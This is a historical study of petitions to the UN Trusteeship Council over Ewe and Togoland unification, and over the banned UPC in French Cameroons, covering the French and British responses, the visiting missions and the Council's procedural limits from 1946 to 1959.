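In the first half of 1946, more than forty Ewe chiefs, notables and officers of associations signed a convention calling for all the Ewe to come under one administration. They sent one copy for the UN to the French commissioner in Togoland on 31 May and another to the colonial secretary of the Gold Coast on 3 June. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records* (1947) contain two letters about whether these copies arrived. In June 1947, Augustino de Souza, a signatory in Lomé, sent the Secretary-General a new copy and asked whether the documents had reached him. E. Amu, writing from Accra in July, had concluded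 that the copy from the Gold Coast never arrived.

The Trusteeship Council did not exist when the two governments received these copies, so its rules did not yet require them to forward anything. The episode still shows the danger of petitioning through the administering authority, because the signatories waited a year before learning they needed to write again.

Delegates from all three territories founded the All-Ewe Conference in Accra on 9 June 1946. Its first petition, a telegram of 1 April 1947, referred to the convention and called for a united Eweland, the petitioners' name for the area (All Ewe Conference, 1947). The UN issued it as a two-page document. The conference made its full case in a 24-page petition of 9 August (All Ewe Conference, 1947).

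In the longer petition, the Conference argued that the Ewe shared one origin, language and culture, and that nobody had consulted them about any of the borders. It also argued that the two administrations were leading them in opposite directions. Britain practised "adaptation", preparing colonial peoples to govern themselves through their own institutions, while France practised "assimilation", which aimed to make them French citizens. The Conference therefore asked the UN to place all the Ewe under one administering authority, which the Ewe would choose in a plebiscite, but it did not yet ask for independence.

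A branch of the Conference among Ewe living in the Belgian Congo already wanted Britain to administer the united territory. It asked the Council to send a commission to see the situation first-hand, and said that if other Ewe disagreed, the majority should decide.

### The joint reply of France and the United Kingdom

France and the United Kingdom sent joint observations on 17 November 1947, three days before the session opened and eleven days after the normal deadline under the Council's rules.

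The two governments conceded more than governments usually did when petitioners complained about them. They accepted that the Ewe were a distinct people with legitimate grievances. They suspected that the delegates to the All-Ewe Conference had appointed themselves, but thought that its aims were "those of the mass of the Ewe people". The British government doubted that the chiefs had consulted their people before signing the convention, but thought that the people would have approved it.

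The governments nevertheless rejected both ways of changing the borders, because they did not want to turn West Africa into "a mosaic of rival countries". They argued that a territory for the Ewe alone would be an enclave with limited resources. Reuniting the two Togolands would create a larger unit, but only the German administration had linked its peoples. In the north, the old border between the British and German colonies had separated peoples whom the new border had brought together, and reunification could divide them again.

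The objection about the north was serious, and it came up again throughout the next decade. The argument about common bonds was weaker, because most colonies in the region, including the Gold Coast, had also joined different peoples under one European government.

The governments offered to ease the effects of the border without moving it. They would lift restrictions on travel and local trade, discuss a zone free of customs barriers, prevent double taxation and coordinate schooling. They also wanted a system through which accepted representatives of both territories could suggest practical measures. These measures all depended on the two governments, and they did not allow the Ewe to choose who governed them.

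### Olympio before the Council

On 25 November, according to the United Nations record, the Council put off discussing the substance of the petitions until the Ewe had replied about sending representatives. Because France agreed, the Council also took up a petition that de Souza had written on 4 November, long after the deadline. Laurentie, the French representative, said it would be "absolutely ridiculous" to exclude the petition while examining the others from the same area.

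Sylvanus Olympio came to New York to speak for the Ewe. He worked for a trading company and was a leader of the Comité de l'Unité Togolaise (CUT), then the strongest party in French Togoland. The log of the UN film *Trusteeship Council 2nd Session* (1947) describes him addressing the Council in French and English in December 1947. Khalidy of Iraq was among those who questioned him.

Olympio suggested a plebiscite in which the majority would choose the administering power, and acknowledged that some Ewe preferred Britain and others France. Heise (2021), in *United Nations Colonial Complicity in Decolonization Referenda*, reports that the non-administering members were open to the idea, while the administering authorities worried that it would set a precedent. France had a particular reason to object because it wanted to bring French Togoland into the French Union, the association of France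 and its overseas territories.

The Council responded with resolution 14 (II). According to Olympio's later account, it accepted that most Ewe wanted unification and thought that the measures offered should be replaced by more definite arrangements. The Council did not grant the plebiscite the petitioners had sought.

### Who had to carry out the remedy

Over the next five years, UN bodies repeatedly called for a solution and left most of the work of finding one to the two governments that opposed unification.

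| Date | UN action | Who had to act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1947 | Resolution 14 (II) of the Council called for more definite arrangements | France and the United Kingdom | They consulted inhabitants through a commission but kept the border |
| February 1950 | The visiting mission of 1949 reported that a political solution was needed | The Council and the two governments | The governments decided to enlarge the commission |
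| December 1950 | Assembly resolution 441 (V) called for fair elections to the commission and an inquiry into complaints | Both governments for the elections, France for the inquiry | The governments proposed a joint council instead |
| January 1952 | Assembly resolution 555 (VI) called for a stronger joint council and a thorough mission | The two governments and the Council | The joint council failed, and a regular mission added the question to its other work |
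| December 1952 | Assembly resolution 652 (VII) returned to the problem of the joint council | France and the United Kingdom | The territories remained separate |

The Standing Consultative Commission brought together officials of both governments and representatives of the two territories. Inhabitants could use it to raise practical problems caused by the border.

The 1949 visiting mission saw the problem as more than a practical one. Its report described the Ewe demand as "a nationalistic movement" and called for a solution in the interest of peace in the region. France and the United Kingdom then decided to expand the commission to find out what the inhabitants really wanted. The Council endorsed the plan and hoped that the enlarged commission would represent the different groups fairly.

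Its membership soon became the main dispute. The president of CUT complained to the UN about the method of election in French Togoland and alleged that people had gone to prison for wanting elections to follow local custom. Other petitioners contradicted him. In resolution 441 (V), printed in the UN General Assembly's *The Ewe problem*, the Assembly stressed the need for democratic elections and recommended that France investigate the complaints and report to the Council, which left France to judge whether its own election methods reflected the views of the population.

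French policy then became less favourable to the unificationists. Heise reports that from 1951 French decrees obstructed public meetings, and that the authorities expanded the electoral register in a way that kept CUT supporters off it. CUT boycotted elections to representative bodies until 1955, and the pro-French Parti togolais du progrès won them. The boycott also weakened CUT's standing at the UN. A draft speech for the British representative in December 1952 argued that the unificationists turned to the UN because they doubted they could win a majority at home.

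Historians disagree about how far France manipulated elections. Heise cites D. E. K. Amenumey, who had little doubt that it did so systematically, and Alexander Keese, who found only isolated instances. The restrictions on meetings make the results of these years hard to read as a fair measure of opinion, but a boycott also left the unificationists without vote counts of their own.

### Consultation among the administering states in 1951

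The administering states made their joint reply of 1947 public, but they also consulted in private. The US State Department's *The Ewe question in the Trusteeship Council* lists fifteen documents dated between 3 and 21 July 1951, when the Council was considering the problem. The first is the minutes of a New York meeting attended only by the Council's administering members. On 13 July, Léon Pignon of the French delegation passed a memorandum to Francis Sayre, the American representative. American officials also recorded six conversations on the question between 10 and 17 July.

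The list gives dates and participants, so it is evidence of regular contact but not of an agreed policy. The contact mattered because the administering states could block any Council resolution by voting together. The petitioners took no part in these meetings, so they could not correct what governments told one another.

Heise quotes a British official who wrote in March 1950 that his government could make no progress with the French on consulting the inhabitants. In public, however, the two governments continued to say that the movement was a reaction to the economic hardships of the border and that their own measures could relieve those hardships.

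### From Ewe to Togoland unification

By 1951 the petitioners had changed their demand. They now wanted French and British Togoland, including the northern areas where few Ewe lived, to be reunited as one independent country. At a hearing in December 1952, a representative of China asked Olympio about the change. *The Ewe and Togoland unification problem* (1952), the UN General Assembly's record of the hearing, contains his explanation.

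Olympio said that his organization "had merely bowed to the facts". He explained that the United Kingdom would not tolerate any discussion of the Gold Coast Ewe at the UN, and that two visiting missions had said the matter was outside their competence. He said reuniting the Togolands would bring together at least three-quarters of the Ewe, as a first step towards uniting them all. He added that there had always been a strong movement for the reunification of Togoland.

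By 1947 the two governments had noticed that some signatories of the Ewe convention were also founders of CUT, which wanted to reunite the Togolands. They used this to cast doubt on what the inhabitants really wanted. But the limits of the trusteeship system clearly influenced which demand the petitioners took to New York. The UN kept to those limits in the 1956 plebiscite. Graphic Online's *The brouhaha over Togoland Plebiscite* points out that only six districts of British Togoland took part, and that the Ewe of Peki, Tongu and Anlo in the Gold Coast did not.

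Olympio also needed new allies for the new demand, so he allied with the Togoland Congress in British Togoland. Its leader was Senyo Antor, the politician whose school visit had led to the teacher J. J. Amoa losing his post. Their parties issued a joint declaration demanding that the two governments give up their authority over the territories. Under their plan, a UN high commissioner would govern a united Togoland for five years, after which it would become independent.

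#### The petitioners who opposed unification

The Parti togolais du progrès, founded in 1946 by Pedro Olympio, had opposed the Ewe movement from the start. A second opponent, the Union des Chefs et des Populations du Nord, broke away from CUT in 1951, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *French Togoland (1946-1960)*. Representatives of both parties contradicted the unificationists before the Fourth Committee during the Assembly's 1951–52 session.

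The unificationists dismissed these parties as creations of France. Antor said the French government controlled the Parti togolais du progrès, and his colleague A. K. Odame said its members acted under pressure. Heise also finds that the French authorities supported both parties as a counterweight to CUT. The northerners may still have had views of their own. In British Togoland, the Dagomba and Mamprusi had an obvious reason to prefer integration with the Gold Coast, which would keep their peoples together.

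Olympio's own statements suggest that his support was uneven. He told the Fourth Committee that his party had overwhelming backing in what he called the more advanced southern part of French Togoland. He described the party's opponents as illiterate nominees whom the administration had brought down from the north. This description probably did not reassure northerners about their place in a united Togoland.

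### The joint council and the visiting mission of 1952

On 18 January 1952 the Assembly adopted resolution 555 (VI), which has the same title as the December record, the UN General Assembly's *The Ewe and Togoland unification problem* (1952). The two governments had proposed a joint council of representatives from both territories. The Assembly noted objections that the plan was inadequate and would not represent everyone fairly, and expressed concern about tension in the territories. It recommended that the governments consult the parties on how to elect the council's members and let it consider every aspect of unification.

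Odame, who sat on the joint council, described the result to the Fourth Committee that December. His people had wanted elections by universal suffrage and equal numbers from each territory. He said the governments ignored both suggestions, wrote the agenda, and kept its scope so narrow that the council became useless. He thought they intended the council to fail so that the people of Togoland would seem unfit for independence. His claim about their motives is hard to prove, but his complaint about the agenda is more telling, because the Assembly had specifically asked for a body that could discuss unification.

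Resolution 555 (VI) also let the Trusteeship Council choose between a special mission and the next periodic one. The Council chose the periodic mission, which reached Lomé on 21 August 1952, leaving only a few weeks for the inquiry and the report. Antor said that the mission spent just ten days in British Togoland and did not meet the political parties there to discuss the joint council.

Olympio described the mission's stay in French Togoland in detail. He said that the governor refused the unificationists permission to use a football ground, so they planned their rally in de Souza's coconut plantation outside Lomé. The authorities closed the frontier and stopped chiefs on their way to the rally, and the mission did not attend. Police surrounded the mission's offices and kept petitioners away, although some delegations got through. In searches before the mission arrived, police had seized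 petitions that were ready for it. According to Odame, people from French Togoland had to carry their letters across the border and hand them over in British Togoland.

Political leaders made these accusations, and Olympio expected France to deny them. The mission listed the main incidents as allegations alongside the local authorities' replies, without settling the matter. Olympio compared this with the Standing Committee on Petitions, which he said treated an African's statement as an allegation and the administering authority's denial as the truth. His comparison was fair as a description of the method, but the mission could have questioned witnesses in the territory, which the committee in New York could not do.

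Olympio also observed that the mission had accepted as fact that most people in the two territories wanted unification. He thought the mission should therefore have proposed how to bring it about. The mission had received 2,899 communications on the subject at one place alone. France's representative told the Council that the number of communications had no importance at all.

Neither side's figures are easy to rely on. Olympio said his organization had asked its sections to write to the mission in support of the joint declaration, so the number of letters partly reflected how well the parties could organize. Antor claimed 176,593 members for his alliance in British Togoland, which would be 46 per cent of the territory's 383,563 inhabitants, including children. He said the alliance kept a register that any visiting mission could examine. Examining it would have been a better test than counting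 letters.

The Council responded to the mission's report with resolution 643 (XI). Olympio told the Fourth Committee that the Council had tried to dispose of the problem without offending anybody and had "buried all petitions". He asked whether his people should turn to riots and civil disobedience, then said they rejected violence and still trusted the Charter.

Later that month the Assembly adopted resolution 652 (VII), which again relied on the two governments, this time to restore a joint council acceptable to the parties. In August 1953 a youth association in Ho, British Togoland, was still addressing the Secretary-General about a joint council. Its resolution is in the Bodleian Archives' *Correspondence and other papers, 1953-1954*.

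### The plan for a broadside of petitions

By 1953 the United Kingdom was working with Kwame Nkrumah, the elected leader of the Gold Coast, on a plan to bring British Togoland into the Gold Coast when it became independent. Nkrumah also spoke of liberating French Togoland later, which worried France. Heise writes that the British and French agreed on a common strategy at the UN, and quotes a plan marked "Most Secret" that recommended having the UN "bombarded by a broadside of petitions" in favour of integration and ruled out a plebiscite.

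Someone stole the plan from Nkrumah's office, and it reached Antor, who disclosed it to the UN in 1953. *'Most secret' politics in Togoland* (Antor, Ecker and colleagues, 1953), a 27-page pamphlet printed in New York, then presented it to a wider public. Heise takes the wording from this pamphlet, and Antor and his co-authors had strong reasons to embarrass the British. However, Heise also cites a British telegram of August 1953 in connection with the theft, which makes it unlikely that Antor invented the plan.

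The unificationists also organized petitions, and doing so was not improper in itself. Government involvement was different because Council members treated petitions as a way to hear from inhabitants independently of the administering authority. If a government and its political partner arranged the petitions, the Council would hear the government's position twice, once in its observations and once in letters that seemed to come from the public.

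The plan seems to have backfired. Heise judges that the disclosure ensured the UN would never accept integration without a popular vote, which the plan was meant to avoid.

The Togoland Congress continued to petition by ordinary means, sending a petition for unification from Hohoe on 28 July 1953 (Togoland Congress, 1953). The UN circulated it on 7 August under rule 24, which meant that the Council would not normally examine it separately. This mattered less to the Congress than it would have to a villager with a private complaint, because the Congress had addressed the petition to the Fourth Committee, where its representatives could still ask to speak.

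### The 200,000 communications and the vote

In 1954 the United Kingdom announced that it wanted to end the trusteeship over British Togoland, because the Gold Coast would soon be independent. Haiti's representative warned the Assembly that France would then try to draw French Togoland into the French Union, and that Togoland as a whole would disappear. In the same year French police arrested Olympio, who lost the right to vote and to stand for office.

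The Council sent another visiting mission to both territories in August and September 1955, to recommend how to settle the future of British Togoland. According to the United Nations study of those years, most of the more than 200,000 communications that the mission received were slogans and statements favouring one political outcome or another. The mission sent fewer than 100 to the Secretary-General for circulation as petitions. It treated the rest as intended for its own information, as rule 84 allowed.

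This was a defensible way to handle slogans, since the Council could not have examined so many messages individually. The mission, whose main task was to find out what people wanted, could also use the messages as evidence. But other governments did not see them, so only the mission could notice a specific grievance among the slogans.

The mission recommended a plebiscite in British Togoland, with the result decided separately in each of four areas. In November 1955 the British colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, met the French minister for overseas territories, Henri Teitgen, to discuss the proposal. Teitgen objected to the four areas. Heise's account, based on French records, shows that the ministers agreed to hold two separate votes, and that France would not announce its own until the British one was over. Teitgen also wanted an assurance that the questions in British Togoland would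 not refer to French Togoland, even indirectly.

Olympio saw no reason why both Togolands could not vote in 1957. The Assembly narrowly defeated amendments that favoured the unificationists. Voters could choose union with an independent Gold Coast, or separation from it and continued trusteeship until the territory's future was settled. The ballot did not offer reunification. On 9 May 1956, British Togoland as a whole chose union, although the Ewe districts in the south voted for separation.

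### Did the governments nullify the right to petition?

Julius Heise argues more broadly that France and the United Kingdom nullified the right to petition in Togoland by deliberately postponing decisions, overburdening the review process and using restrictive rules of procedure. He is concerned with whether this right, written into the Charter, still had any force, as well as with the fate of one demand.

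The evidence of deliberate delay is strongest for the French referendum. The French government timed it so that the UN could not consider the two territories together, and recorded its reasons. It is less clear whether the earlier delays were deliberate. Olympio believed that the Council held back the 1952 mission to give the authorities time to crush his movement. The timing hurt the unificationists, but the Assembly had given the Council the option of waiting for the regular mission.

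The overload of petitions is harder to blame on the two governments alone. The stolen plan shows that the British side and its partners considered flooding the UN with petitions, but the unificationists also asked their supporters to write in large numbers, and by 1955 campaigners for different outcomes were all sending slogans. The volume, whoever caused it, gave the mission a good reason not to circulate most of the petitions.

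The restrictive rules had mixed effects. The UN could not consider the original Ewe demand in full because the Gold Coast was excluded, but this limit came from the scope of the trusteeship system, not the petition procedure. Under that procedure, Olympio obtained a hearing at the Council's second session, and France waived the deadline for one of the early petitions. Rules 24 and 84 kept later petitions from being examined individually, but their subject was already on the UN's agenda.

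Heise's own work contains much of the evidence against a complete nullification. In *Securitising Decolonisation* (2024), Heise describes the movement's access to the UN as a privilege no other dependent people enjoyed, and writes that unification dominated the trusteeship system for more than a decade. The Assembly discussed it at every annual session from 1950 to 1956. The United Nations' *Requests for hearings* include one made even after the plebiscite, by petitioners who wanted to speak about the future of French Togoland. *Temporalities of independence and closure* (2025) goes further, arguing that trusteeship widened the room for political action in Togoland, while restrictive policies in Cameroon curtailed the independence movement there.

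Petitions also had some effect on what governments could do. The British had to hold a plebiscite that the secret plan had ruled out. In July 1956 France asked the Council to supervise its referendum in French Togoland, which offered a choice between autonomy within the French Union and continued trusteeship. The Council split seven to seven, so the request failed. Heise attributes this partly to the unificationists' past accusations of election rigging. France held the referendum without UN observers and won it by a landslide, but the Assembly did not accept that the result was enough to end the trusteeship. It sent a mission, which called for new elections under universal suffrage and UN supervision.

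Petitions only partly explain these events. The Gold Coast's approaching independence forced a decision about British Togoland, and many anti-colonial states cared more about that independence than about reunification. The wars and crises of 1956 also made members less willing to trust France. Still, without nine years of petitions and hearings, few delegations would have known enough about elections in French Togoland to object to them.

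The word "nullified" therefore overstates what happened to the right to petition, though it describes what happened to the demand for unification quite well. The petitioners could make the UN discuss Togoland, but the two governments still controlled when the votes were held and, largely, what choices were on the ballot. CUT won when French Togoland finally held a UN-supervised election in 1958, and Olympio led the country to independence two years later. By then British Togoland had been part of independent Ghana, formerly the Gold Coast, for three years.

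## Petitions from banned parties in Cameroon

In Togoland, France opposed unification but usually replied to petitions about it. In French Cameroons, it banned the main nationalist party in 1955 and later refused to comment on what the party's members wrote to the UN. The Council had designed its procedure around consulting the governing state and had no rule for a state that refused to take part.

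### The UPC and the unrest of 1955

The Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC), whose leader Ruben Um Nyobe had spoken to the Fourth Committee in 1952, wanted independence and the reunification of French and British Cameroons. It had close ties to a women's organization, UDEFEC, and a youth organization, the Jeunesse Démocratique du Cameroun (JDC). The French authorities put the UPC's membership at about 8,000, while the party claimed about 30,000. According to Lasky's *Long shadow of the 'maquis'* (2025), the French had tried to hold the party back with election fraud, surveillance and arrests, but it grew anyway.

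A new high commissioner, Roland Pré, arrived in January 1955. On 22 April the UPC and its allies issued a joint proclamation demanding immediate independence, and a month later violence broke out in several towns. According to the French account in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Summary Record of the Three Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting* (1956), the UPC held illegal meetings on public roads from 22 May and its followers attacked the police who came to disperse them. Over the next few days, crowds attacked prisons and government buildings, and the police opened fire.

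Historians have since described the beginning of the violence differently. France and Cameroon appointed a joint commission of historians, which studied 1,100 boxes of archives, including newly declassified French documents. Its report, *France’s involvement and engagement in suppressing independence and opposition movements in Cameroon*, states that the street clashes resulted from opponents or the security forces disrupting well-attended UPC rallies.

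The French authorities counted 26 dead, of whom 21 were UPC demonstrators, and 565 arrests. UPC petitioners wrote of 5,000 deaths and 20,000 refugees.

On 13 July 1955 the French government dissolved the UPC, UDEFEC and the JDC by decree, under a 1936 law against combat groups and armed militias. The commission found that Pré and other officials had lobbied ministers in Paris for the decree. Many activists then went into hiding or crossed into British Cameroons, where the UPC was still legal.

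### What the petitioners expected

One of the party's local committees, from the New-Bell district of Douala, petitioned against the ban from the British side of the border. In the UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from Local Committee of the "Union des Populations du Cameroun"* (1955), which the UN circulated that September, the committee's members argued that French ministers had no right to dissolve a Cameroonian party because Cameroon was an international trust territory and not part of France. They also declared their support for the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

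The committee asked for the release of people imprisoned without trial and for Pré's recall to France. It also wanted the UN to send a special mission to investigate. The Council could not order the releases or the recall, but it could have sent a mission, as it had to Western Samoa in 1947.

Terretta (2013), in *African Activists in Independence-Era United Nations Trust Territories*, finds that activists across the African trust territories took the same approach. They combined the Declaration with the UN Charter and the trusteeship agreements, and argued that self-determination was a human right. Terretta calls this a revolutionary legal strategy for dealing with the governing states. Cameroonian activists also had an ally in the New York-based International League of the Rights of Man, the first human rights organization to gain consultative status at the UN.

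The petitioners treated the Charter as law that the UN would apply to France, which was more than Article 87(b) provided for. The Council could only examine their complaint and make recommendations. Their reading of the trusteeship agreements was still reasonable, since the agreements did bind France, and no other body was open to them.

### The Standing Committee considers the ban

In February 1956 the Standing Committee on Petitions examined more than 200 petitions about the unrest. Its chairman, Jaipal of India, apologized to the French special representative for asking him the same questions so often. He explained that it was difficult to examine petitions without the petitioners present.

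Jaipal thought that both the UPC and its Cameroonian opponents had greatly exaggerated. He rejected the claims of 5,000 deaths and thousands of destroyed huts, and a story that a UN submarine was waiting to help the UPC. He accepted that some party members had marched in military formation with clubs and knives, and he praised the police for their restraint in the first three days. He also accepted that the authorities had censored the UPC's mail, searched its offices and taken action against its meetings.

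Jaipal had serious doubts about the ban. The French representative had conceded that the authorities had found no precise plan of revolt. France had never declared a state of emergency, and it had brought the situation under control quickly. Jaipal would have expected a judge to lead an inquiry before the government dissolved a large party. He saw no evidence that the women's organization had armed groups, and he considered the 1936 law obsolete, since the French parliament had passed it to deal with fascist groups.

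These strong objections came from a member who had just accepted much of the French account. The Soviet representative, Bendryshev, went further. He wanted the committee to express regret that France had not secured all parties' right to hold meetings, and he objected to French restrictions on telegrams to the UN.

Jaipal said the committee had heard three accounts, from the UPC, its opponents and the French authorities. The commission concluded that French officials had created parties to counter the UPC, and that leaders of such parties wrote petitions contradicting the UPC's. This makes the opponents' account less valuable as independent evidence. The committee could not have known how closely some of these petitioners worked with the administration.

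### Replies to organizations that no longer existed

The UPC and its allies were still legal when they sent many of these petitions, but they no longer existed under French law by the time the Council came to answer in early 1956. UN officials reported that many of their letters to the organizations had come back as undeliverable.

The Standing Committee still had to recommend an answer to each petition, but some members thought the Council could not communicate with organizations that had lost their legal standing. Belgium proposed leaving the petitioner out of the committee's standard reply and only noting the government's observations, and the committee agreed by four votes to two in each case. According to the United Nations study of those years, the committee still produced a recommendation on every petition.

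This satisfied the rule on recommendations but removed much of the purpose of a reply. It also let the French decree affect complaints made before France issued it.

The Secretary-General asked the Council what to do about the returned letters. France suggested writing to the individuals who had signed the petitions, and India supported the idea. The Soviet representative added that the Secretary-General could report to the Council again if too many of these letters were also returned. The Council made no final decision, but the Secretary-General followed the French suggestion.

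The arrangement was sensible because a person could still receive a letter after a party had been dissolved. The French authorities already had the signatories' names from the petitions, so the letters would reveal little new. The main difficulty was finding the petitioners, since several wrote that they were living in the *maquis*, the bush where UPC members hid, and others had fled abroad.

### The 33,000 communications

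A visiting mission chaired by Max Dorsinville of Haiti toured the two Cameroons from October to December 1955. Many inhabitants tried to reach it. Africa Is Country's *The unfinished business between Cameroon and France* (2017) describes how French officials intercepted mail and telegrams and kept nationalist demonstrators away from the mission. The commission likewise concluded that the colonial authorities controlled the mission's work.

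The mission declined to receive communications that came through the dissolved organizations, although the Council's rules allowed anyone to petition. These communications then went to New York, mainly in large packages. The mission had accepted many others but could not read them individually, and took their contents into account only to some extent.

About 33,000 communications were waiting for classification in early 1956. The Secretary-General asked the Council for guidance, and the Council appointed Australia and India to study the communications. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Final report of the Committee on Communications from the Cameroons* (1956) gives the results.

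| Contents | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Political demands, general complaints, and views on the unrest and the ban | About 32,400 | Considered with the territory's annual review, or covered by an earlier resolution |
| Claims for lost property | 364 | Individual examination |
| Reports of relatives killed, wounded, imprisoned or missing | 60 | Individual examination |
| Other specific complaints and requests | 82 | Individual examination |
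| Vague or inconsequential personal complaints, some of them unsigned or illegible | 123 | No individual examination |

The Council kept 506 communications, about 1.5 per cent of the total, for individual examination. The two countries had searched the packages twice to find them. Without this search, a complaint about a missing son could easily have remained in a package of political demands.

Nearly two thirds of the property claims came from the Mungo region. Christine Tebana, a UDEFEC member from Loum, was living in the maquis and signed her letter with a thumbprint. She said that the security forces had looted and destroyed her home when they could not find her, and that she had no news of her children, aged six and seven. Mathias Fone, a joiner and planter from the same town, listed tools, sewing machines, bicycles, a five-room hut and the belongings of his wife, who he said had died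 in the unrest.

The claims were imperfect evidence. Several petitioners blamed "the colonialists and their lackeys" in almost the same words, so someone had probably helped them write. In one letter, someone had crossed out a total of 150,730 francs and written 500,655 francs without explanation. But many lists were detailed enough for a local inquiry to check, and 364 claims suggest that the destruction of property was more serious than Jaipal had assumed in February.

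The committee only sorted and summarized the claims, and its report mentions no such inquiry. Many claimants probably never received a decision on the substance of their claims. After its backlog was re-sorted, the Council refused 547 petitions as inadmissible, and its Committee on Classification later cited that refusal as a precedent for rejecting such claims.

### France and Britain refuse to comment

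France answered the petitions about the events of May 1955 but later stopped replying to petitions from the banned organizations. It told the UN that it could not consider a document from a legally prohibited organization or from a person claiming to belong to one.

Britain took a similar position in its own territory. The UPC had run in the March 1957 elections there but won no seats. Later that year it and its affiliates lost their legal status in British Cameroons too, and the governor-general of Nigeria deported thirteen of their leaders. On 17 December the British delegation told the Council that it would not recognize UPC petitions about British Cameroons dated after 30 May 1957, or send observations on them.

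The refusals left 82 petitions unexamined at the Council's session in early 1958, according to the United Nations study of practice from 1957 to 1959.

| Territory concerned | Unexamined petitions | Government that refused to comment |
|---|---|---|
| British Cameroons | 40 | United Kingdom |
| French Cameroons | 21 | France |
| Both | 21 | Both |

Another 28 petitions were only partly examined. The study mentions eight about both territories on which Britain had commented but France had not.

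#### Half an answer

The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petitions concerning the Trust Territories of the Cameroons* (1958), a working paper by UN officials, shows what information the Standing Committee had in such cases. In January 1957 a UPC committee at Wang protested against elections France had held in French Cameroons the previous month. It alleged that a district officer had killed a chief who refused to vote, and complained of a fire at a UPC office in British Cameroons.

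Britain reported that the fire had destroyed a grass roof and some papers, that the occupants had moved next door, and that the house soon had a new zinc roof. France replied that it could not consider a document from a prohibited organization, so it gave the committee no account of the alleged killing.

France did comment when the petitioners did not write in the party's name. Genevieve Sipoufo and others had complained about the same elections and alleged that the authorities had arrested 249 UPC members in the Saa area. France answered that voting at Saa had been peaceful and turnout high. Its reply did not specifically address the alleged arrests, but it gave the committee something to question.

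A third petition shows how much the committee needed a reliable source. In March 1957, the chairman of an association of notables from the Kribi region wrote that French measures had been very harsh and that more than 1,975 people had been decapitated in Sanaga-Maritime, a UPC stronghold. France answered that his association did not exist and that Kribi was peaceful, but did not address the claim about Sanaga-Maritime.

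The petitioner's figure was almost certainly far too high, but there had been killings for the UN to investigate. The commission later found that French operations around Éséka, which began with the December elections, had killed almost 300 people. It also documented a massacre of unarmed civilians at Ékité on 30 and 31 December 1956, which the official account had presented as a legitimate counter-attack.

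#### Could the Council have continued without them?

The Council reported the facts about the 82 unexamined petitions to the General Assembly. In the summer of 1959 the Standing Committee left another 59 petitions unexamined because of the French position. The Soviet representative argued that the committee and the Council should have examined them anyway.

His argument was stronger because Article 87(b) required consultation with the administering authority, not its agreement, and France had received the petitions and chosen not to comment. The UN had also shown with South West Africa that it could write alternative rules when a governing state refused to cooperate.

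Without a French reply, the committee would often have had only an allegation to consider. But it could have asked petitioners for evidence or recommended that the Council request an inquiry. By leaving the petitions unexamined, it in effect let France and Britain decide whose complaints the UN would consider.

### The dispute over 700 more petitions

At the same session, the Soviet representative charged that the Council had adopted resolutions on more than 700 other petitions from French Cameroons without really examining them. The representative blamed France for failing to cooperate and the Standing Committee for how it had handled the petitions. In response, France cited its own inquiries and its special representative, and the committee's chairman cited the rules.

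The chairman used "examination" to mean following the committee's procedure, while the Soviet side meant testing the facts. A resolution could satisfy the rules even if it only repeated the government's position. With so many petitions at one session, the committee cannot have spent long on most of them. That makes the Soviet charge plausible, though it does not show that France had failed to look into the complaints.

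The choice of special representative also affected how much the committee could learn. According to a committee report in the UN Trusteeship Council papers, France sent Xavier Deniau in March 1958 to answer questions about petitions from French Cameroons. The commission says Deniau, the head of the territory's external relations service, took part in French propaganda against the UPC at the UN. He was therefore not a neutral witness, though his answers may have been accurate.

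### Why Cameroon's outcome differed from Togoland's

French Togoland reached independence relatively peacefully under the leader of its main petitioning party. A war was under way in Cameroon, where French forces had killed Um Nyobe in September 1958. Petitioners in both territories used the same procedure and sent the UN huge numbers of letters, so the quantity of petitions does not explain the difference.

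Maria Ketzmerick-Calandrino and Julius Heise argue in *Temporalities of independence and closure* that timing shaped how much international recognition each movement gained. The dates support their argument. Sylvanus Olympio spoke to the Council in 1947, a year before the UPC was founded, and the General Assembly took up the Togoland question every year from 1950. When France dissolved the UPC, the party had been petitioning for only a few years, and many delegations knew it mainly through accounts of the violence.

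The ban itself was probably more important. French officials harassed Olympio's party, but it could still stand in the UN-supervised election of 1958, which it won. The UPC could not stand in French Cameroon's elections of December 1956. It called for a boycott, and its new armed wing tried to obstruct the vote. Turnout was above 40 per cent across the territory but only 12 per cent in Sanaga-Maritime, according to Lasky. The low turnout suggests strong support for the party there, but the boycott gave it no seats and no election result to show the UN.

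Togoland's petitioners also benefited from the Gold Coast's approaching independence, which drew the UN's attention to both sides of the Togoland border.

Historians disagree about how far France caused the war. Africa Is a Country presents the UPC's turn to violence as a result of the ban, which had closed every legal route. The French government had argued that the party's violence made the ban necessary. The events of May 1955 give the French argument some support, since Jaipal accepted that armed UPC groups had besieged public buildings. But organized guerrilla warfare began only after the ban, and the commission considers the December 1956 elections the tipping point. The commission also concluded that France waged a war of decolonization in Cameroon. Bainkong (2025), in *Colonial & Post-independence Struggles*, reports that France publicly acknowledged its responsibility after both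 heads of state received the findings.

The UN did not give Cameroonians the kind of election that had changed the outcome in Togoland. A second visiting mission came in late 1958 and made inquiries that the commission describes as limited and tightly controlled. The mission supported the Cameroonian government of Ahmadou Ahidjo, who had by then adopted the UPC's demands for independence and reunification. In March 1959 the government secured the UN's agreement to end trusteeship without the inhabitants first having a say in the form of the new state. Cameroon became independent on 1 January 1960. The ban on the UPC ended the following month, by which time its members could no longer petition the Council about their country.

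## What the Council could recommend and what petitioners obtained

The Council could recommend, but not order, that France lift the ban on the UPC or free a prisoner. The Charter set this limit, and the Council added others through its own rules and practices.

### Limits in the Charter and limits the Council chose

The Council's recommendations did not bind the administering authorities, although the trusteeship agreements did. Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge at the International Court of Justice, argued in a 1955 opinion on South West Africa that a state under UN supervision still had to consider such recommendations in good faith and give reasons if it rejected one. But only states could bring cases to the Court, so a petitioner could not enforce even this modest duty.

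Article 87(d) of the Charter might have supported stronger action, since it allowed the UN to take "these and other actions" that conformed to the terms of the trusteeship agreements. The governing states had negotiated those terms, so the clause probably could not have supported anything they strongly opposed, but the Council seems to have made little attempt to test this. The United Nations study of 1957 to 1959 reports that neither the Council nor the General Assembly took any action under the clause, and the United Nations study of the early 1960s found no decisions under it.

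Under rule 97, the Council needed the administering authority's agreement to conduct a special investigation. The Charter similarly required the Council to agree the dates of periodic visiting missions with the administering authority. Changing rule 97 alone would have achieved little, since a mission could hardly work in a territory whose government refused to let it in.

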